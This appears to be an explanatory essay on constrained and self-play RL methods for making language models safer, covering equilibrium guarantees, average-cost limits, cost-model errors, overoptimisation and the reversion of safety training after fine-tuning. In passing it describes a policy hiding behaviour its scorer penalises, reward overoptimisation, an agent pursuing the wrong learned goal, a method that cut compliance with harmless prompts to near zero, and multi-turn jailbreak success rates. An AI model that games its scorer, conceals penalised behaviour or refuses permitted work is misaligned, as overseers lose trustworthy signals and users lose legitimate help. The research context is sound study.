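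The theory concerns a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. Liu, Jiang and colleagues proved that at equilibrium the defender's answer to every possible prompt scores at least zero, which counts as safe. The proof depends on one assumption, that a plain refusal scores exactly zero. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would switch to that prompt and the defender would then do better by refusing it, so the two could not have been at equilibrium.

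This guarantee applies to every prompt, unlike an average-cost limit. It holds only if training reaches equilibrium, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues say is hard to achieve exactly. In the theorem, "safe" also means that the scoring model rates an answer as safe, so an unsafe answer that the scorer wrongly passes still counts as safe.

Jaques reported up to 95% fewer harmful outputs with a 5% rise in refusals. The 95% is a best case, from a set of plainly harmful requests on which Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. The same model's compliance with harmless prompts that look suspicious fell from 98.4% to 93.6%. The average improvement across the harmful-request tests was between 33% and 45% for the four models that already had safety training. On the test where Qwen2.5-7B did worst, its rate of harmful answers fell from 86.4% to 48.9%. An automated attacker that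 works over several messages still succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 80% of the time, down from 88%.

Self-play seems to account for some of the improvement. Liu, Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-14B only as a defender, against a fixed set of attacks. On the same difficult test, its rate of harmful answers was 74.2% before training, 50.5% after defender-only training and 37.2% after self-play. Experience with several learning agents also helps with the engineering. The two roles pull one network in opposite directions, and the team found it critical to normalise each role's learning signal separately.

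The Peking University group has also used equilibrium to find common ground between cultures. Guoxi Zhang, Jiawei Chen and colleagues, including Jiaming Ji and Yang, presented the method at the ACL conference in 2026. Several language models take turns proposing and refining written guidelines. Each model's score rises when a guideline fits its own values and when the others accept it, and falls when the guideline repeats an earlier one. The method searches for a Nash equilibrium, which the group treats as consensus. Training other models on the negotiations reduced a measure of cultural distance by up to 95.53%. The group also ran large human studies, which matter more than the equilibrium because agreement between models that stand in for cultures doesn't establish that people agree.

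### What a pretrained model makes unnecessary

Detailed knowledge of RL algorithms transfers less well. PPO, the algorithm used in Safe RLHF, keeps training stable in two main ways. A second network, the critic, predicts future reward so that a single lucky or unlucky episode has less influence, and "clipping" limits how far each update can move the policy. Both are valuable for a robot that starts with random movements, but less so for a language model, which after pretraining already puts most of its probability on a few sensible next words.

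In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) removed these devices one by one. Clipping affected less than 5% of each batch on average, and training went about as well without it. Reducing the noise with the critic's predictions made results worse, because the predictions were biased. REINFORCE, a much older and simpler method, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across their datasets and models.

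A variant called RLOO did better still. It samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. If three responses score 2, 4 and 9, the third gets 9 − 3 = +6 and becomes more likely, while the first gets 2 − 6.5 = −4.5 and becomes less likely. Like the method in the self-play paper, RLOO needs no critic.

Knowledge of PPO is still useful, since it took people who understood the algorithm well to see which parts they could drop. The result also comes from tasks where the model writes one response and gets one score. *Back to Basics* did not test agents that take hundreds of actions and see the result of each, which are closer to the robots for which researchers developed the critic.

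In *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao argues more broadly that priors from language pretraining finally made RL work across many tasks. Yao divides RL into three parts: the algorithm, the environment in which the agent acts, and the priors, meaning what the agent knows before training begins. Researchers concentrated on the algorithm for a long time, but Yao concludes that choosing what to train AI to do, and measuring whether it has really improved, now matters more than the training method. *The Second Half* is an essay rather than an experiment, although *Back to Basics* fits its argument well.

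In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Will Brown, who leads applied research at the AI company Prime Intellect, described training agents for long tasks as more than choosing an RL algorithm. Agents often face tasks where nobody can simply check the answer. Somebody has to build tasks, simulated worlds and scoring methods that stay useful when the agent does something unexpected. This is one practitioner's view, but it suggests that agents have made one part of an RL background, experience building environments, more valuable. People who worked on Safety-Gymnasium or OmniSafe have a good deal of that experience.

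### What has to be learned

Annotation is the least familiar job for someone from robotics. A researcher has to decide what counts as harm, how to word the questions and what to do when annotators disagree. The PKU-SafeRLHF results showed that better data can improve a model more than a better training method can.

Evaluation is harder too, since a model can look safe for bad reasons. Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested a rival method, LLM-LAT, which almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B but also cut its compliance with harmless prompts from 92.4% to 0.4%. Measuring only harm would have missed that failure. They also used different judges and tests with predefined labels to check that their own model had not just learned the quirks of the classifier that scored its training.

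Much of the engineering of language models also has no counterpart in a robot simulator. PPO typically holds up to four large models in memory at once, and Safe RLHF adds a cost model. Training can also damage abilities it wasn't meant to change. When Qwen2.5-14B was trained by self-play alone, its win rate on a general instruction-following test dropped from 36.9% to 21.0%. Mixing in 30,000 ordinary examples, with answers written by the original model, brought it back to 38.1%.

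### Careers and hiring

Several researchers have moved from safe RL to language model alignment. Joshua Achiam worked on CPO, then went to OpenAI, and is one of many co-authors on the company's GPT-4 technical report. Mickel Liu worked on BeaverTails and Safe RLHF in Beijing and is now at the University of Washington, where Liu has used self-play to bring multi-agent RL into the same line of research. Jiaming Ji stayed in Yang's group but moved from Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe to language datasets. Ji's papers with Yang from 2025 and 2026 include a legal safety benchmark, a study of truthfulness in models that reason about images, and a system that restricts which tools an AI agent can acquire.

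These careers show that the move is possible but not how often it works, because researchers who tried it and gave up don't have a comparable publication record. All three researchers also had early access to strong groups, which may have mattered as much as their training in RL.

There are signs of demand for alignment work in China. In October 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, began setting up a Model-Alignment & Preparedness department in its AI lab, Seed. The Chinese outlet The Paper called it the first such department at a Chinese frontier lab, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). The department will write specifications for how models should behave, and will handle safety evaluations, alignment training, protective systems and risk monitoring. It also aims to keep AI agents within the limits that people have authorised,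 a problem that a safe-RL researcher would recognise. But the first staff will come from ByteDance's existing Responsible AI and Chat teams, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026), and neither report gives a figure for new jobs.

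## Does constraining measured harm address the core problems of alignment?

Alignment researchers often split the problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means writing a training objective that expresses what people want. Inner alignment means getting a model that pursues that objective rather than some other goal that happened to earn high reward during training. In the winter of 2019–20, soon after OpenAI released Safety Gym, several researchers on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, debated how much safe RL contributes to either.

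Rohin Shah read Safety Gym as a proposal to specify objectives with a reward and constraints, so that the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty. Evan Hubinger likewise considered constraints part of the objective, written in a slightly different way, and so saw constrained RL mainly as a contribution to outer alignment.

Hubinger's doubts concerned exploration, which can happen within or across episodes. An episode is one run of a task, from one reset to the next. In within-episode exploration, the policy gathers information that helps it in the current run. For example, OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, would check how much health a powerful monster had left. In across-episode exploration, the training algorithm makes the agent try things that may lose reward now but provide data for later updates, for instance by having it act randomly some of the time. Safety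 Gym counts violations throughout training, so it mostly measures the safety of across-episode exploration.

Suppose an agent in a maze has learned to look for a green arrow, when its designers wanted it to reach the end of the maze. Better exploration will help it find the arrow in a larger maze, but the agent has no reason to try both the arrow and the end to learn which one the designers meant. Hubinger argued that an agent explores to serve the goal it already has, not to correct that goal. A cost limit would rule out some routes to the arrow without changing the agent's goal.

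Alex Ray, who had worked on Safety Gym, replied that the boundaries between episodes would probably fade, since people learn without them, and that the two kinds of exploration would then merge. Hubinger largely accepted this but thought the problem would remain, because an agent with the wrong goal would still explore only to further that goal. Shah noted that the policies trained in Safety Gym do not have an internal goal that they plan towards. Nobody in the exchange had an experiment to settle the matter. If Hubinger is right about what constraints are, they can improve how an objective is specified, but they give no assurance about what the trained model pursues.

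### Rare harm in a safe average

A limit on average cost is incomplete even as a statement of what people want, because low-cost responses can offset harmful ones. Suppose a model gives 100 responses, of which 95 have a cost of −1 and five have a cost of +10. The average is −0.45, which satisfies a limit of zero, although one response in twenty is badly harmful. The model would fail a stricter limit of −3. But if the 95 harmless responses became blander and scored −4, the average would fall to −3.3 and the model would pass, even with the same five harmful responses.

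Three groups of researchers have tried to strengthen the constraint. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, were concerned that a measured average might be low by luck. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the model against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost. It then tests the finished model on prompts held back from training and releases it only if:

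average cost + t × s / √m ≤ 0

Here m is the number of test responses, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t depends on the confidence required. If the model fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". In the example above, s is about 2.4. With 100 test responses and 90% confidence, t is 1.29 and the left side comes to −0.14, so the model passes. HC-RLHF gives more certainty about the average cost, but it still limits only the average.

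The guarantee also assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution and that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. In 30 trials with a small model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, the highest that the chosen setting allows, 30 trials without a failure would happen only about 4% of the time. However, every candidate passed the final test, so the trials did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

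*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) targets the rare cases directly. Its method, RAD, compares the new model's full distribution of costs with that of a reference model, normally the one training started from. The new model's costs are "stochastically smaller" if, when each model's responses are ranked from least to most costly, its cost is no higher than the reference model's at any point in the ranking. Statisticians call this relation first-order stochastic dominance.

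Suppose the starting model had 95 responses at +1 and five at +8. Training that moves these to −1 and +10 lowers the average from 1.35 to −0.45, but the five worst responses get worse, so the new model does not meet the dominance condition. RAD's training constraint is looser. It adds up the improvements across the ranking, without subtracting any deterioration, and requires the total to reach a set amount. In this example, the total would be 1.9 despite the worse tail. The guarantee therefore holds in full only if no part of the ranking gets worse, which Chittepu and colleagues say is typically close to true by the end of training.

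RAD can also give more weight to the responses with the highest cost. If only the worst 5% count, the improvement in the example is zero and the model fails, as it should. A tail-weighted version produced safe responses 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 92% for RAD with equal weights. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, but its worst responses had lower costs, and the reward model rated it less helpful. These safety figures come from the same cost model that guided the training. On HarmBench, a separate set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini preferred the tail-weighted version in 28.6% of cases and Safe RLHF in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. That difference is well within the variation between training runs.

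Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the adjustable multiplier with a large fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit d:

maximise average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − d)

If the car in the driving example is fined only for collisions beyond the permitted 0.1 per trip, the fine no longer has to be exact. Any fine above 16 makes the 20% mixture the best policy. Pandit and colleagues proved that if no reward exceeds R_max, the best policy breaks the limit by at most ε as long as the fine, λ, is at least R_max/ε. With rewards of up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, this guarantee requires λ to be at least 100.

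In practice, they chose a moderate λ by experiment instead of using R_max, so the proof does not apply to the models they trained. They also state that the method enforces safety on average, because a limit on every response would make training brittle. The model with five harmful responses would receive no penalty. For harmlessness, human judges preferred the method's responses in 677 comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 455, but the method also used a new cost model, so the penalty may not be the reason.

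### When the cost model is wrong

These guarantees all apply to a score produced by a neural network. This is a particular weakness for HC-RLHF because Chittepu and colleagues trained its cost model only on comparisons, without the safety-label terms that Dai and colleagues had used. Nothing in its training sets zero as the border between safe and unsafe, so HC-RLHF can show with 90% confidence that the average score is below zero without showing that people would call the average response safe.

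Pandit and colleagues also found faults in the original Safe RLHF cost model, which appeared to react to words more than to meaning. For example, it marked as unsafe a response that refused to help somebody obtain government data and called social engineering dangerous and unethical. Of 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model, the cost model classified only 94 as safe, while human experts judged at least 714 safe. Most of the errors were false alarms, since the experts agreed with 86 of the cost model's 94 safe labels. Its accuracy was far below the roughly 85% that Dai and colleagues measured, though differences in the prompts and labelling rules may explain part of the gap.

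Pandit and colleagues blame the use of comparisons. Five responses yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so they argue that the comparisons outweigh the labels and can push a safe response's cost above zero. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues published, each comparison comes with two label terms, so the number of label terms grows in proportion. The keyword examples are better evidence against the cost model than this argument.

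Training makes such errors more serious because it searches for responses that score well, including those that score well by mistake. This leads to overoptimisation, in which a learned score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats overoptimisation as a central concern in RLHF, citing experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who trained models against an imperfect reward model and checked them with a stronger one. Past a certain point, more training lowered the scores that the stronger model gave. A policy can also learn to hide the behaviour that the scorer penalises instead of stopping it.

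In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) showed on a small scale that constraints can help with overoptimisation. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and another measured whether the reply had the same purpose, such as asking a question. Instead of human judges, they used an average of other measures of text quality and variety.

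Training on either score alone made the quality measure rise and then fall. The turning point is called the proxy point. Because the two scores were correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two points found separately. The proxy points then served as constraints. The most successful version kept the model as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each score to equal its proxy point. In this version, the multiplier on a constraint can become negative, so training lowers a score that has overshot.

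This version reached higher final quality than ordinary PPO and was more stable when training ran three times as long. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower made the results worse. The targets therefore need to be accurate, and finding them requires some access to the true measure of quality, which Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness of their approach. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a learned reward model and likewise located the turning point with a separate "gold" model.

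Safe RLHF has part of this protection. Once the average cost is within the limit, the multiplier falls and training puts less pressure on the cost model. But the helpfulness score has no upper limit, and training will make a harmful response more likely if it scores high for helpfulness and the cost model mistakenly gives it a low cost. People still have to examine the responses themselves, and a constraint can only reduce how far the policy drifts between checks.

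### Does the training last?

Yang's group has produced some of the evidence that alignment training may be shallow. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that language models are "elastic", meaning that further training easily pulls them back towards what they learned in pretraining. The theory treats a model as a way of compressing data. When the model is trained on new data, its compression of each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, compression worsens roughly 1,000 times as much for the alignment data as for the pretraining data. The proof makes strong assumptions about how the data are distributed, and it treats the datasets as if the model had compressed them all together.

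One experiment fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets, saving versions a third of the way through, two thirds of the way through and at the end. It then trained earlier versions on the responses of later ones, and later versions on the responses of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, with gaps ranging from 0.1719 against 0.1721 to 0.2268 against 0.3229. However, the lower loss could also mean that the earlier versions' text was easier to predict.

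A second experiment more closely resembles tampering with a safe model. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones, and scored the results with the Safe RLHF cost model. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer, but they deteriorated faster during the unsafe training and ended up less safe. The drop then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models (tested on Qwen versions with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining.

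The same rebound appeared when they reversed the order on a film-review task, training for negative reviews first and positive ones second. Elasticity would therefore undo a small amount of any fine-tuning, good or bad, rather than specifically favouring harmful behaviour. They also saw the rebound with DPO, but they did not test models trained with constrained RL, so whether Safe RLHF lasts any better is an open question. There is no obvious reason why it should, since the multiplier acts only during training and anyone who later fine-tunes a downloaded model can leave the constraint out.

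Later work suggests that a model's behaviour can revert without the model fully returning to its original state. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models whose behaviour had returned to its starting level still gave higher probability to the text from their first round of fine-tuning than the original model did, and the difference grew with the length of that round. They also relearned the behaviour faster. A pull towards pretraining does not explain these traces by itself. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that some training examples cause much more reversion than others, chiefly those that differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted. If so, developers could reduce reversion by screening later fine-tuning data.

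The group does not present constrained training as a complete answer. Its *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* names four goals: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. It divides the work into forward alignment, which trains a system to behave well, and backward alignment, which gathers evidence about whether the training worked and governs how people use the system. Safe RLHF is a forward alignment method. The rebound experiments are a good reason to work on backward alignment too, since a model can pass a safety test and then lose its safe behaviour after training on a few hundred new examples.

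### Harm during training

Safe RL was first developed to address a different problem, that an agent might do damage while it is still learning. This matters little in Safe RLHF, where harmful answers written during training go to the scoring networks rather than to users, so exceeding the limit in the early rounds hurts nobody. It matters much more for an agent that learns by using real tools or a live network, where each trial has consequences.

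Safety Gym's measure of cost during training suits this case well. The Lagrangian algorithms suit it less well because their multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. Ray repeated a joke that the field's agents learn not to run into a wall by running into it millions of times. Ray thought that, for now, anything that lets agents learn from fewer trials probably also makes them safer.

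Shah pointed to another family of methods, which use the engineer's knowledge to prevent accidents from the start. A person can watch the agent and block dangerous actions, or a program called a shield can check each action against a formal rule before the agent carries it out. These methods only work if someone can recognise a dangerous action in advance, which is feasible for a collision or a forbidden network connection but much harder for a misleading answer.
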